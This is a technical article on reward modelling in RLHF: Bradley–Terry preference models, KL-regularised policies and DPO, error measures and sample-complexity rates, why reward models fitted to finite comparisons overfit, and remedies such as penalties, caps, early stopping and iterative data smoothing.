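# Reward overfitting and sample-complexity rates in learning from pairwise human preferences

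## What is learned from pairwise comparisons, and how is the error measured?

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is a family of methods for training AI systems, especially language models, on people's judgements of which of two outputs is better. Developers adopted it because qualities such as tact or helpfulness are hard to express as a formula, and because most people find it easier to compare two answers than to write an ideal one. It became widely known through ChatGPT. RLHF is now one stage of "post-training", the work that turns a raw text predictor into an assistant (Lambert, 2026, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*). The other stages are imitating good example answers and reinforcement learning on tasks whose answers a program can check.

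Anything learned from n pairwise comparisons will contain some error, because raters are inconsistent and the comparisons cover only a small part of the possible prompts and responses. How large this error is and how quickly it shrinks as n grows depend on what the comparisons are supposed to reveal and what counts as an error, and published results differ on both.

### From comparisons to a reward

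*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a statistical survey by Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) that shares its main title with Lambert's book, takes its running example from PRISM, a dataset of human feedback on the answers of many language models. The prompt was "Do you know who the South African president is?" Flan-T5-XXL answered "Jacob Zuma". GPT-4 said that Cyril Ramaphosa was president as of its last update and advised checking a recent source. The rater preferred GPT-4's answer. This comparison is a triple consisting of a prompt x, a preferred response a⁺ and a rejected response a⁻. It shows which response the rater preferred, but not how strongly, or whether the reason was accuracy, caution or length.

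A policy π is a model viewed as a rule that assigns each prompt x a probability distribution over responses, where π(a|x) is the probability of response a. A language model builds its response one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, so π(a|x) is a product of many token probabilities. Most of the theory ignores this and treats the whole response as a single action. Each prompt is drawn independently from a fixed distribution, and the episode ends after the policy responds once. Theorists call this setting a contextual bandit. The data are n triples (x, a⁺, a⁻), and the two responses in each triple come from some sampling policy μ, often the model before preference training.

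To get from choices to quantities, nearly everyone uses the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It assumes that each response has a hidden true reward r*(x,a), and that a rater prefers a to b with probability

P*(a ≻ b | x) = σ(r*(x,a) − r*(x,b)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

The logistic function σ turns any difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 50%, a difference of 1 gives 73%, a difference of 2 gives 88% and a difference of 4 gives 98%. Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, derive the formula by assuming that a rater perceives each reward with random noise added and picks whichever looks larger. This gives exactly the logistic formula if the noise terms are independent and follow the standard Gumbel distribution, a skewed bell curve. The assumption is convenient but fairly strong, because it gives all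 raters the same reward function and rules out cycles in which people tend to prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a.

A reward model r is a function that developers fit to the comparisons in the hope that it resembles r*. The usual fitting criterion is the logistic loss, which for one comparison is

−log σ(r(x,a⁺) − r(x,a⁻)).

If r scores both responses equally, the loss is log 2, about 0.69. It falls to 0.13 if the preferred response scores 2 points higher and rises to 2.13 if it scores 2 points lower. The sum of the losses over all n comparisons is the negative logarithm of the probability of the observed choices under r, so the r that minimizes this sum is the maximum likelihood estimate (MLE).

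The reward model is usually a pretrained language model whose output layer is replaced with one that produces a single number. Theorists often assume that only this last layer is trained, so the reward is linear, r(x,a) = θ·φ(x,a), where φ(x,a) is the network's vector representation of the prompt and response and θ is a vector of weights. Liu and colleagues point out that fitting θ is then ordinary logistic regression on the differences φ(x,a⁺) − φ(x,a⁻). The number of entries in φ is the dimension d in many error bounds, and it is 4,096 for LLaMA 7B and 12,288 for GPT-3.

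Comparisons determine a reward only up to a constant for each prompt. Let r′(x,a) = r(x,a) + c(x), where c may be any function of the prompt. Then

r′(x,a) − r′(x,b) = [r(x,a) + c(x)] − [r(x,b) + c(x)] = r(x,a) − r(x,b).

The constant cancels, so r and r′ predict the same choices and have the same loss on every dataset. A claim that a fitted reward is within 0.1 of the true one therefore has no meaning until the constant is fixed. *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2023) fixes it by requiring the weights in θ to sum to zero. *Beyond RLHF* (2025) instead subtracts each prompt's average reward over responses drawn from μ.

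### From a reward to a policy

A policy that simply maximised the fitted reward would drift towards responses unlike anything the raters saw, where the reward model may be badly wrong. Developers therefore penalise distance from a reference policy π0, the model before preference training. They measure the distance by KL divergence,

KL(π‖π0) = Σₐ π(a|x) log[π(a|x)/π0(a|x)],

which is zero when the two distributions agree and positive otherwise. The KL-regularised objective is

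J(π) = E[r(x,a)] − (1/η)·E[KL(π‖π0)],

with prompts from the fixed distribution and responses from π. A larger η means a weaker penalty. The policy that maximises J has a closed form:

π_r(a|x) = π0(a|x)·exp(η r(x,a)) / Z(x), where Z(x) = Σ_b π0(b|x)·exp(η r(x,b)).

The proof is short. Taking logarithms of the formula gives r(x,a) = (1/η) log[π_r(a|x)/π0(a|x)] + (1/η) log Z(x). Put this into the objective for a single prompt and the π0 terms cancel, which leaves

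J(π) = (1/η) log Z(x) − (1/η) KL(π‖π_r).

The first term does not depend on π, and the second reaches its optimum, zero, exactly when π = π_r. Replacing r with the true reward r* gives the target policy π*(a|x) ∝ π0(a|x)·exp(η r*(x,a)). *Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) and *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (Kim, Yun and colleagues, 2026) both use this target.

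Suppose, with invented numbers, that the reference policy answers the question about South Africa with "Zuma" 80% of the time and "Ramaphosa" 20% of the time, and that the second answer has a true reward 2 points higher. The formula multiplies the odds of the better answer by exp(2η), so the target policy gives it 65% of the time with η = 1 and 99% of the time with η = 3. For any finite η, the target policy still gives both answers some of the time. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) presents this as an advantage over older theoretical frameworks, since real language models also sample their answers. The unknowable constant c(x) doesn't affect the target policy either, because adding it to the reward multiplies both the numerator and Z(x) by exp(η c(x)).

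Z(x) is a sum over every possible response, which makes the formula expensive to use directly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a method due to Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, gets round this by running the formula backwards. Any policy π is the optimal policy for some reward, namely (1/η) log[π(a|x)/π0(a|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt, and that term drops out of every comparison. Inserting this implied reward into the logistic loss gives the DPO loss,

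−log σ( (1/η) log[π(a⁺|x)/π0(a⁺|x)] − (1/η) log[π(a⁻|x)/π0(a⁻|x)] ).

Developers minimise this loss directly over policies, without a separate reward model or reinforcement learning. Statistically, this is still maximum likelihood estimation under the Bradley–Terry model, with the policy serving as the reward function.

Rafailov and colleagues and Zeng and colleagues write the penalty strength 1/η as β, Liu and colleagues write it as τ, and Kim and colleagues write it as γ. *Beyond RLHF* also uses β for the penalty, but its γ is an exponent in a different preference model, P*(a ≻ b | x) = π*(a|x)^γ / (π*(a|x)^γ + π*(b|x)^γ). That framework assumes an ideal language model π* whose own probabilities generate the raters' choices, and it defines π* without the reference policy. Two theorems about convergence to "π*" may therefore concern different targets.

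### Six measures of error

Here r̂ is the fitted reward, P̂ is the set of preference probabilities it implies, and π̂ is the learned policy. Results in this field use six main measures of error.

| Measure | Definition | Responses that count |
|---|---|---|
| Squared error in preference probability | E[(P̂ − P*)²] | pairs like those in the data |
| Squared error in reward | E[(r̂ − r*)²], after fixing the constant | those in the data or, a harder test, those of the target policy |
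| Forward KL | KL(π*‖π̂) | those of the target policy |
| Reverse KL | KL(π̂‖π*) | those of the learned policy |
| Regularised gap | J(π*) − J(π̂), under the true reward | those of both policies |
| Regret | E[maxₐ r*(x,a)] − E[r*(x,a)] with a from π̂ | the best response and those of the learned policy |

The first measure is the closest to the data, but it can make a reward model look more accurate than it is. Because σ flattens out at both ends, mistaking a reward difference of 0 for 1 shifts the predicted probability by 23 percentage points, whereas mistaking 6 for 7 shifts it by less than 0.2. A model can therefore predict choices almost perfectly and still be far off on the rewards of pairs in which one option is strongly preferred. For this reason, bounds that convert error in preference probabilities into error in rewards include a constant that grows exponentially with the range of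 the rewards.

Forward and reverse KL penalise different faults. Suppose the target splits its answers evenly between two responses and the learned policy gives the first one 99% of the time. The forward KL is 1.61 and the reverse KL is 0.64. If the learned policy gives the first response 99.99% of the time, the forward KL rises to 3.9 and the reverse KL to only 0.69. As that share approaches 100%, the forward KL grows without limit, but the reverse KL never exceeds log 2. Forward KL thus heavily penalises a policy that has dropped a response the target would give, while reverse KL heavily penalises one that gives responses the target would almost never give. The naming is inconsistent across papers. Zeng and colleagues use "forward" for KL(π‖π0), which Zhao and colleagues and most other theorists call reverse.

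The regularised gap is the reverse KL multiplied by 1/η. Applying the identity that proved the closed form to the true reward and averaging over prompts gives J(π*) − J(π̂) = (1/η)·KL(π̂‖π*).

Regret leaves out the penalty and measures only how much true reward the policy forgoes. Zhu and colleagues use it, and their optimal policy always picks the single best response. Regret can differ sharply from the regularised gap. In the example with η = 1, the target policy has a regularised gap of zero by definition, yet 35% of the time it gives the worse answer, whose reward is 2 points lower, so its regret is 0.70. Studies of online learning, where new comparisons arrive during training, often use "regret" to mean a running total instead. *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* (2025), which works with the KL-regularised problem, proves a total of order log T over T rounds, or an average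 of order (log T)/T per round.

### From bounds to numbers of comparisons

An asymptotic result describes what happens as n goes to infinity, while a non-asymptotic bound holds at a stated n with a stated probability, usually written 1 − δ. *Beyond RLHF* contains a typical non-asymptotic bound. If the target policy belongs to a finite set Π of candidates, then with probability at least 1 − δ the maximum likelihood policy has a squared error in preference probability of at most 4 ln(|Π|/δ)/n. With a million candidates, δ = 0.05 and 10,000 comparisons, the bound is 0.0067, or a typical error of about 8 percentage points. The probability is over random draws of the dataset, so up to one dataset in twenty may give a larger error.

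That guarantee covers pairs of responses from the sampling policy μ. The developer cares about responses the target or the learned policy would give, and these may be rare in the data. The coverage coefficient C measures how poorly the data cover them. In its simplest form, C is the largest value of π*(a|x)/μ(a|x), and the average error under π* can be up to C times the average error under μ. If the target gives some response half the time and μ gives it once in a thousand, C is at least 500. Kim and colleagues use a finer version, which compares how widely the two policies spread their responses across the features φ. It never exceeds the largest ratio and may be much smaller. Some theorems require good coverage only of the target policy, while others require it of every policy the learner might end up with, which is a much stronger requirement.

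When the data come from the reference policy π0, the KL penalty itself limits how far the optimal policy π* can move from the data distribution. The closed form of π* implies that π*(a|x)/π0(a|x) is at most exp(η × the range of the rewards). For rewards that span 5 points, this bound is about 150 at η = 1 and about 22,000 at η = 2.

The sample complexity is the number of comparisons needed to bring the error below ε, and it follows directly from the rate. An error of A/n falls below ε once n exceeds A/ε, and an error of A/√n does so once n exceeds A²/ε². Halving the error therefore takes twice the data at the fast rate, 1/n, and four times the data at the slow rate, 1/√n. With A = 1, an error of 0.01 takes 100 comparisons at the fast rate and 10,000 at the slow one. Zhao and colleagues' main result is that, for small ε, order 1/ε comparisons suffice for a regularised gap of ε, whereas earlier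 analyses required order 1/ε². At realistic sample sizes, however, the constants can make the fast-rate bound worse than the slow-rate one. For example, a bound of 50/n is worse than one of 1/√n until n passes 2,500.

The rate also depends on whether the error measure is squared. A squared reward error of order 1/n is equivalent to a typical reward error of order 1/√n. KL divergence behaves like a squared distance when two policies are close, so it also tends to shrink at the 1/n rate. Kim and colleagues prove lower bounds of both kinds in one theorem, which applies to any learner with a fixed dataset. In the hardest cases, ignoring factors of dimension, the error in the policy's parameters is at least of order √(C/n) and the forward KL is at least of order C/n.

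## Why does a reward model fitted to finite comparisons overfit?

### The one-epoch rule

Developers usually train a reward model for a single epoch, or one pass through the comparisons. This practice goes back to InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT. In *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022) trained its 6-billion-parameter reward model on rankings of responses to about 33,000 prompts. Changing the learning rate by up to 50% made little difference, but extra epochs quickly overfitted the model to the training data, and the loss on held-out comparisons clearly rose.

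The team also saw overfitting within a single epoch when they shuffled all the comparisons into one dataset. Each labeller ranked between four and nine responses to a prompt. A ranking of nine contains 36 pairwise comparisons, and each response appears in eight of them, so after shuffling, the model could train on the same response in eight separate updates. Processing all of a prompt's comparisons in a single update solved the problem. Overfitting therefore comes from repeating responses, whether in a second epoch or through overlapping comparisons in the first.

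During the first pass over the data, as long as every comparison is new and independent of the others, each training step follows, on average, the gradient of the loss on the whole population of comparisons. From the second pass on, the steps follow the loss on the sample, whose minimum can lie far from the true reward.

Later evidence makes the rule look less strict. In *RewardBench 2*, Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues (2025) trained reward models with various base models, datasets, learning rates and numbers of epochs. For each combination of base model and data, they listed the model that scored best on the benchmark itself. Of these 18 models, 8 had trained for two epochs, which suggests that a second epoch is roughly neutral. They also note that other developers had recently released reward models trained for multiple epochs without discussing any tests behind that choice.

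The results may differ from InstructGPT's partly because the two teams measured different things. Ouyang and colleagues tracked the logistic loss, which is especially high when a model is confident and wrong. Malik and colleagues counted how often a model gave the best of four responses the highest score, which doesn't depend on the model's confidence. A model can become badly overconfident, and its loss can rise sharply, without any change in how it ranks responses. The two teams also used different base models and comparisons, which may matter too.

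### One comparison and an infinite reward gap

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2024), in *Iterative Data Smoothing*, reproduce the problem with one prompt and three possible responses, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. The dataset contains a thousand comparisons between responses 1 and 2, but only one between responses 1 and 3. Raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly, so response 1 wins each comparison with probability σ(1) ≈ 0.73.

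The thousand comparisons between responses 1 and 2 give an accurate estimate of their reward gap. If response 1 wins k of them, the fitted gap r̂₁ − r̂₂ is log[k/(1000 − k)], which is usually within 0.15 of the true value, 1. Responses 1 and 3 are compared only once. Let d = r̂₁ − r̂₃. If response 1 wins, the loss on that comparison is log(1 + e^(−d)), which keeps falling as d grows, so the MLE of d is +∞. If response 3 wins, which happens with probability 0.27, the loss is log(1 + e^d) and the MLE of d is −∞.

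On new comparisons of responses 1 and 3, the expected loss is

0.73·log(1 + e^(−d)) + 0.27·log(1 + e^d).

The expected logistic loss for a fitted reward gap d is lowest, at 0.58, when d equals the true gap of 1. It is 2.69 at d = 10 and 7.31 at d = −10, and it grows without limit in both directions because each response sometimes wins and an infinite gap gives one of these outcomes a probability of zero.

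Theorem 2.2 of Zhu and colleagues turns the example into a general statement. For every n above 500 there is a three-response problem in which, with probability at least 0.09, the MLE's expected loss on new comparisons exceeds that of the true reward by more than any constant one cares to name. The proof keeps the rewards 1, 0 and 0. Each comparison independently pits response 1 against response 3 with probability 1/n, and against response 2 otherwise. The probability that the sample contains exactly one comparison with response 3 is

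n · (1/n) · (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) = (1 − 1/n)^(n−1) ≈ 1/e ≈ 0.37.

Response 3 wins that comparison with probability 0.27, and 0.37 × 0.27 is about 0.10. The proof rounds the two factors down to 0.36 and 0.26, which gives 0.09.

This result greatly understates how often the expected test loss is infinite. The proof covers only samples in which response 3 wins its one comparison, but the expected loss is also infinite when response 1 wins that comparison, or when response 3 has two or more comparisons that all go the same way. Together, these cases make up about 51% of samples when n is large. Another 37% contain no comparison with response 3 and leave its reward undetermined. Only about 12% of samples give a finite estimate.

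The direction of the error matters for the policy. A policy that maximises the fitted reward picks response 3 if that response won its only comparison, which lowers the policy's true reward by 1 point. Zhu and colleagues derive this as a corollary, again with probability at least 0.09. They add that the probability of an arbitrarily large loss approaches 1 as the number of responses grows. More responses also make the policy more likely to choose a poor one. If ten poor responses each meet response 1 once, the probability that at least one wins is 1 − 0.73¹⁰, or about 96%, in which case the maximising policy picks a poor response.

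One obvious fix is to cap the rewards. The table shows what happens in the original example if the fitted gap between responses 1 and 3 cannot exceed 10 points in either direction. The figures are for the case where new comparisons involve response 3 about once in a thousand, as the old ones did, and the fitted gap between responses 1 and 2 is exactly right.

| Winner of the single comparison | Cap on the gap | Excess loss on new comparisons | Response with the highest fitted reward |
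|---|---|---|---|
| Response 1 | none | infinite | 1 (correct) |
| Response 1 | 10 | 0.002 | 1 (correct) |
| Response 3 | none | infinite | 3 (wrong) |
| Response 3 | 10 | 0.007 | 3 (wrong) |

With the cap, the excess loss is at most about 1% of the smallest achievable loss, so a developer who checked held-out comparisons would probably not notice a problem. But response 3 still gets the highest fitted reward whenever it won, and a smaller cap would not change that. A moderate KL penalty does not help much either. If the reference policy chooses each response a third of the time and η = 1, a fitted lead of 10 points makes the policy choose response 3 more than 99.9% of the time.

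### When the maximum likelihood estimate is finite

In 1957, the mathematician Lester Ford proved that the Bradley–Terry model has a finite maximum likelihood estimate (MLE) exactly when, for every split of the items into two groups, some item in each group beats an item in the other. The MLE is then unique, apart from a constant added to every score, which comparisons cannot determine.

The condition is necessary because, if group A wins every comparison against group B, raising all the rewards in A by the same amount lowers the loss on each comparison between the groups and leaves the loss within each group unchanged. The loss can therefore always fall further, and no finite rewards minimise it. If the two groups are never compared, raising A's rewards doesn't change the loss, so the gap between the groups is arbitrary. If every split of the responses into two groups has wins in both directions,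 driving the rewards infinitely far apart puts some winner infinitely far below the response it beat, which makes the loss infinite. The minimum must then lie at finite rewards.

In the three-response example, the condition fails for the split between response 3 and the other two, even though comparisons link all three. As Zhu and colleagues note, such links are enough to identify the rewards from unlimited data. With a finite sample, the estimated rewards are finite only if each side of every split also wins at least one comparison against the other.

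Real preference data usually violate Ford's condition. Most responses appear in one comparison, or in a handful from the same ranking, so a model with a separate reward for every response would make nearly all its reward gaps infinite. Kim, Seo and colleagues (2024), in *Margin Matching Preference Optimization*, attribute the problem to the labels. Recording only the winner sets the target preference probability at 1, which the model can reach only with an infinite reward gap. This happens only for pairs whose labels all agree. If ten raters judge the same pair and split 8 to 2, the loss is smallest at a predicted probability of 80%, which corresponds to a gap of about 1.4, but few datasets collect ten judgements per pair.

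What reward models have in practice is shared features. For a linear reward θ·φ(x,a), let zᵢ be the difference vector φ(xᵢ,aᵢ⁺) − φ(xᵢ,aᵢ⁻). Statisticians call the data separable if some θ satisfies θ·zᵢ > 0 for every i, meaning that a single set of weights puts the winner first in every comparison. Multiplying that θ by a growing number t widens every gap, and the total loss,

Σᵢ log(1 + exp(−t θ·zᵢ)),

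tends to zero without reaching it. So there is no finite MLE. The same is true if θ·zᵢ is zero for some comparisons and positive for the rest. In all other cases a finite MLE exists. Ford's condition is the special case in which every response has a weight of its own.

Separability depends heavily on how n compares with the dimension d. If the n difference vectors are linearly independent, which requires n ≤ d, some θ gives θ·zᵢ = 1 for all of them. The data are then separable whatever the raters chose, even if they chose at random. LLaMA 7B has 4,096 features, so this can happen with up to 4,096 comparisons, and a network with all its layers trained can separate far more. Zhu and colleagues intend their three-response problem as a small example of this regime, where the sample is about as large as the dimension and covers some directions much better than others.

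InstructGPT's labellers agreed with one another only about 73% of the time, so a reward model that reproduced every choice in its training set would have fitted a good deal of noise. Even without noise, if the data are separable, the logistic loss keeps pushing the reward gaps between winners and losers towards infinity. *Generalized Preference Optimization* (Tang, Guo and colleagues, 2024) compares it with the hinge loss of support vector machines, which leads to a similar boundary between winners and losers but is zero once every gap exceeds a fixed margin.

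Finite training cannot make score gaps infinite, but there is evidence that real reward models move in this direction. Verhoeven, Mishra and Shutova (2026), in *What do Reward Models Memorize?*, fine-tuned a model with about a billion parameters on two datasets of human preferences, PRISM and COMMUNITY. They trained it separately on 25 random subsets of each dataset, so that each comparison was in 20 subsets and absent from 5. They then measured how much more probability the model gave to the rater's choice when it had trained on that comparison. Pairs between which people saw a large difference in quality were among those with the biggest gains. The researchers' explanation is that the model can safely stretch the score gaps of these easy pairs, which lowers the total loss but has little benefit for new comparisons. The PRISM result is weaker evidence because the training objective there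 used the size of the raters' preferences, but the same pattern appeared in COMMUNITY, where the objective did not. Both results are correlations, and the estimates are noisy because each comparison had only five held-out runs.

### The same divergence in DPO

DPO has no separate reward model, but it minimises the same logistic loss and inherits the same problem. For one comparison, let h be the log-ratio that DPO fits,

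h = log[π(a⁺|x)/π0(a⁺|x)] − log[π(a⁻|x)/π0(a⁻|x)].

The loss, log(1 + exp(−h/η)), falls as h grows for every positive η. If a⁺ wins every comparison with a⁻ in the data, and the policy can set each response's probability freely, the fitted h is infinite and the policy never gives a⁻. Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024), in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences*, point out that this happens however strong the KL penalty is. They also stress that it can happen when raters are not unanimous. If people prefer a⁺ 80% of the time, three comparisons will all favour it with probability 0.8³, or about 51%.

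Suppose that happens, and that the reference policy gives each of the two responses half the time. With η = 1, the target policy gives a⁺ 80% of the time. With η = 0.1, a penalty ten times as strong, it gives a⁺ only 53% of the time. The fully fitted DPO policy gives a⁺ 100% of the time in both cases. The penalty still affects how far the policy has moved when training reaches a given loss. To reduce the loss to 0.13, h must reach 2η, which multiplies the odds of a⁺ by 7.4 with η = 1 but by only 1.2 with η = 0.1. Stopping training early therefore keeps some of the protection the objective was supposed to provide.

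The two-stage method has the same flaw in theory, since an infinite fitted reward outweighs any finite penalty. Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that it is safer in practice because developers regularise the reward model and so, in effect, underfit it. This keeps the rewards finite, so the KL penalty in the second stage can still keep the policy close to the reference policy. DPO skips the reward-modelling stage and so loses this regularisation. The argument is plausible, but it rests on reasoning about the optimum and on what practitioners commonly do, and it does not establish how large the effect is in large models.

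Tang and colleagues give some reason to doubt that the effect is large. On a toy dataset in which response 1 beats 2, 2 beats 3 and 1 beats 3, with a uniform reference policy, DPO kept raising the probability of response 1, while the hinge loss and the squared loss behind IPO, an alternative to DPO, stopped well short of certainty. But when they trained language models to summarise text, the losses reached similar peak performance once each had a suitable penalty strength. They expect DPO to behave reasonably in practice because real preferences are almost never deterministic. That does not fully answer Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues, because a pair labelled only once looks deterministic in the sample whatever people in general prefer. More likely, shared parameters and a limited number of training steps keep the policy from becoming extreme.

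### Overfitting, overoptimisation and a wrong preference model

Overfitting concerns the reward model's predictions on new comparisons, and it can appear before anyone trains a policy. Overoptimisation concerns the policy, whose true reward rises and then falls as training optimises the learned reward further. Zhu and colleagues treat overfitting as a cause of overoptimisation, which it is in the worst case of their example, but the table above shows that either can occur alone. When response 1 wins its single comparison and there is no cap, the expected test loss is infinite but the policy is right. When response 3 wins and there is a cap, the test loss is almost perfect but the policy is wrong.

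Held-out loss is a poor guide to what will happen under strong optimisation because it weights each response by how often it appears in the data, so response 3 counts only once in a thousand comparisons. A policy that maximises reward picks the response with the highest score, however rare it is in the data, and scores based on little data are the most likely to be far too high.

Unlike overfitting, the error from a wrong preference model remains however much data is collected. Suppose people prefer a to b, b to c, and c to a, each 70% of the time. The best Bradley–Terry fit gives all three the same reward and predicts 50% for every pair, so each prediction is off by 20 percentage points regardless of the number of comparisons. Overfitting can occur even when the preference model is correct, as in the earlier three-response example, where raters follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly. Zhu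 and colleagues also tested neural networks under this condition. They replaced human raters with a 6-billion-parameter reward model and drew its choices from the Bradley–Terry formula, using prompts and responses from a public dataset on helpfulness and harmlessness. Reward models with 125 million, 1 billion and 3 billion parameters, fitted to these artificial choices by maximum likelihood, began to overfit after one or two epochs. Zhu and colleagues attribute this to variance in the preference data, though they allow that bias may contribute in real applications.

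Some faults fall between these categories. Verhoeven and colleagues found that their reward models relied on which language model had written a response and on traits of particular groups of users. Such shortcuts predict choices within the dataset, so a validation set drawn at random from it will not expose them. They can raise accuracy on that set and then fail on data from other sources. Collecting more of the same data may only reinforce them.

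### Why consistency does not rule this out

Zhu and colleagues also state a theorem that, for any fixed distribution of comparisons that identifies the rewards, the MLE converges in probability to the true reward as n goes to infinity. This is compatible with Theorem 2.2 because the distribution in Theorem 2.2 depends on n. Response 3 appears with probability 1/n, so the expected number of comparisons that include it is 1 however large n becomes.

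If the probability that a comparison includes response 3 is fixed at 1 in 1,000, then with 1,000 comparisons, the chance that the gap between responses 1 and 3 is infinite or undetermined is about 88%. With 10,000 comparisons, response 3 appears about ten times, and the chance falls to 7%. With 100,000, it is about 2 in a trillion. Because this chance never reaches zero, the average error of the MLE is infinite at every n. The MLE still converges in probability, which requires only that large errors become rare.

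If additional comparisons cover the same responses, the consistency theorem applies and overfitting fades as n grows. In practice, collecting more data for a language model mostly adds new prompts and responses, so the number of rarely seen responses grows with n, much as in Theorem 2.2. The learner then depends on features that carry information from one response to another. Theorem 2.2 also limits the guarantees that can be proved for plain maximum likelihood at a given n. If rewards may be arbitrarily large, no bound can hold for every distribution of comparisons. Even with bounded rewards, a good policy requires enough data on the responses that matter.

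## What keeps a reward model from overfitting?

A reward model can go wrong because a unanimous sample pushes an estimate to infinity, because one rater's choice is a noisy measure of what people prefer, or because the data contain few comparisons for some responses. Most remedies handle infinite estimates well. Fewer help with noisy labels, and sparse data is the hardest of the three problems to fix.

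### Penalties and caps

The oldest remedy adds a charge for large rewards to the loss. Suppose response a beats response b in their only comparison, and let d be the fitted reward gap. With a quadratic penalty of strength λ, the loss is

log(1 + e^(−d)) + (λ/2)d².

This is lowest where its derivative is zero, which means

1/(1 + e^d) = λd.

As d grows from zero, the left side falls from 1/2 towards 0 and the right side rises from 0, so they cross exactly once, at a finite gap.

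| Penalty λ | Fitted gap d | Predicted chance that a wins again |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | infinite | 100% |
| 0.001 | 5.2 | 99.5% |
| 0.01 | 3.4 | 97% |
| 0.1 | 1.6 | 84% |
| 1 | 0.4 | 60% |

The penalty matters less as comparisons accumulate. If a wins 73% of 1,000 comparisons, a penalty of λ = 0.1 on the total loss moves the fitted gap by only about 0.0005. The penalty mainly distorts estimates of strong preferences with little data. If the true gap is 6 points and a wins all ten of its comparisons, the fitted gap is 3.4, and after a hundred straight wins it is still only 5.2. If the developer adds the penalty to the average loss instead of the total, λ has to shrink as n grows for the bias to disappear.

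A penalty can also correct a ranking, which a cap on the gap cannot do. In the earlier three-response example, when response 3 wins its only comparison, a penalty on all three rewards pulls response 3 towards their average, while the thousand comparisons hold response 1 about a point above response 2. Once λ exceeds about 1.5, response 1 ranks first. At λ = 3, it leads response 3 by 0.2 points, and its lead over response 2 shrinks by only 0.01. But an excellent response with only one comparison also ends up near the average.

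Recent work uses such penalties where comparisons are scarce. *Beyond Binary Verifiable Rewards* (2026) fits Bradley–Terry scores to software agents' attempts at a task, with 20 comparisons for a group of eight attempts. Without the quadratic penalty in its loss, an attempt that won every comparison would get an infinite score. *Beyond Binary Preferences* (2026) studies graded judgements such as "slightly better", which require the model to learn thresholds between grades as well as rewards. With no penalty, the rewards of both preferred and rejected responses diverged during training. Penalising the thresholds with λ = 0.1 or 1 also kept the rewards stable, because the loss links the rewards to the thresholds.

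Developers can also bound the reward directly. If the rewards of two responses cannot differ by more than 2 points, the model never predicts a preference above 88%, even for pairs on which 98% of people agree, and more data will not change that. Developers can instead bound the reward model's output during policy training, leaving the model itself unchanged. In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF* (2025), a lower ceiling on the reward reduced overoptimisation, much as raising the KL coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 did. Smooth S-shaped bounds worked better when centred, so that rewards started near zero, where the curve is steepest. Such a bound limits how much the policy can gain from an inflated score, but it does not change the order of the scores, and it shrinks the differences between very good responses.

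### Early stopping

Gradient descent needs infinitely many steps to reach an infinite gap, so stopping it early also keeps the estimate finite. For the single comparison above, let s be the step size multiplied by the number of steps. If training starts at d = 0 and the steps are small, the gap d satisfies d + e^d = 1 + s, so d is 2.2 at s = 10 and 4.6 at s = 100.

These values are close to those from a quadratic penalty with λ = 1/s, which are 1.6 and 3.4. Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2025) prove more generally, in *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression*, that for any smooth convex loss the stopped and penalised weights differ in length by a factor between 0.585 and 3.415, and in direction by at most 45 degrees.

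Their main results concern noisy labels and more features than samples, where the data are always separable. If labels follow the logistic model and features are Gaussian, the expected loss of gradient descent stopped at a suitable time approaches the best possible value as the sample size n grows. If the same algorithm runs to convergence, its expected loss is infinite and its predicted probabilities stay wrong by at least a fixed amount. Stopping early can also improve the choice of winner. For a class of problems in which few features matter, any estimator that reproduces every training label needs exponentially many samples to come close to the best classification error, while stopped gradient descent needs only polynomially many.

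The stopping time in these theorems, however, depends on the true weights. Wu and colleagues describe the result as a guarantee for an optimally tuned stopping time, not a practical algorithm. Developers use the loss on held-out comparisons instead, but the reward model with the lowest loss may not be the best one for training a policy. *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023) tracked small reward models, with 44 million parameters, over five epochs. Their validation losses differed little, and the differences did not predict which models would suffer overoptimisation. The model with the highest validation loss did not, while some with lower losses did.

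Zhu and colleagues explain in a simple case why very short training can help when some responses have few comparisons. If all rewards start equal, one gradient step on the full dataset gives each response a reward proportional to its wins minus its losses. In the three-response example, this difference is typically about +460 for response 1 and at most +1 for response 3, so response 1 ranks first even if it lost its only comparison with response 3. However, this rule favours responses that happen to appear often. A response that won 60 of 100 comparisons has a difference of +20, so it outranks one that won all 15 of its comparisons.

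Developers still mostly stop after one epoch. *Nemotron-Cascade* (2025) reports that one epoch worked better than longer schedules for a 72-billion-parameter Bradley–Terry reward model. *Command A* (2025), Cohere's report on its language model of that name, attributes a "catastrophic collapse" in the second epoch to memorisation. Cohere therefore trained its reward model for one epoch on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons and then on a separate set of 350,000 better ones. The limit may be specific to Bradley–Terry models. In *RLBFF* (2025), the developers trained these for one epoch to avoid overfitting, but trained generative reward models, which produce their judgement as text, for three.

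### Iterative data smoothing

Early stopping leaves even the well-measured gaps unfinished. Zhu and colleagues designed iterative data smoothing to continue training on those gaps without driving the poorly measured ones to infinity. Each comparison i starts with a label yᵢ of 1, meaning that the recorded winner wins for certain. Every epoch then consists of two updates:

1. The reward model takes gradient steps on the logistic loss with the current labels as targets. The step size is α.
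2. Each label moves towards the model's prediction: yᵢ ← (1 − β)yᵢ + βpᵢ, where pᵢ is the updated model's probability that the recorded winner wins.

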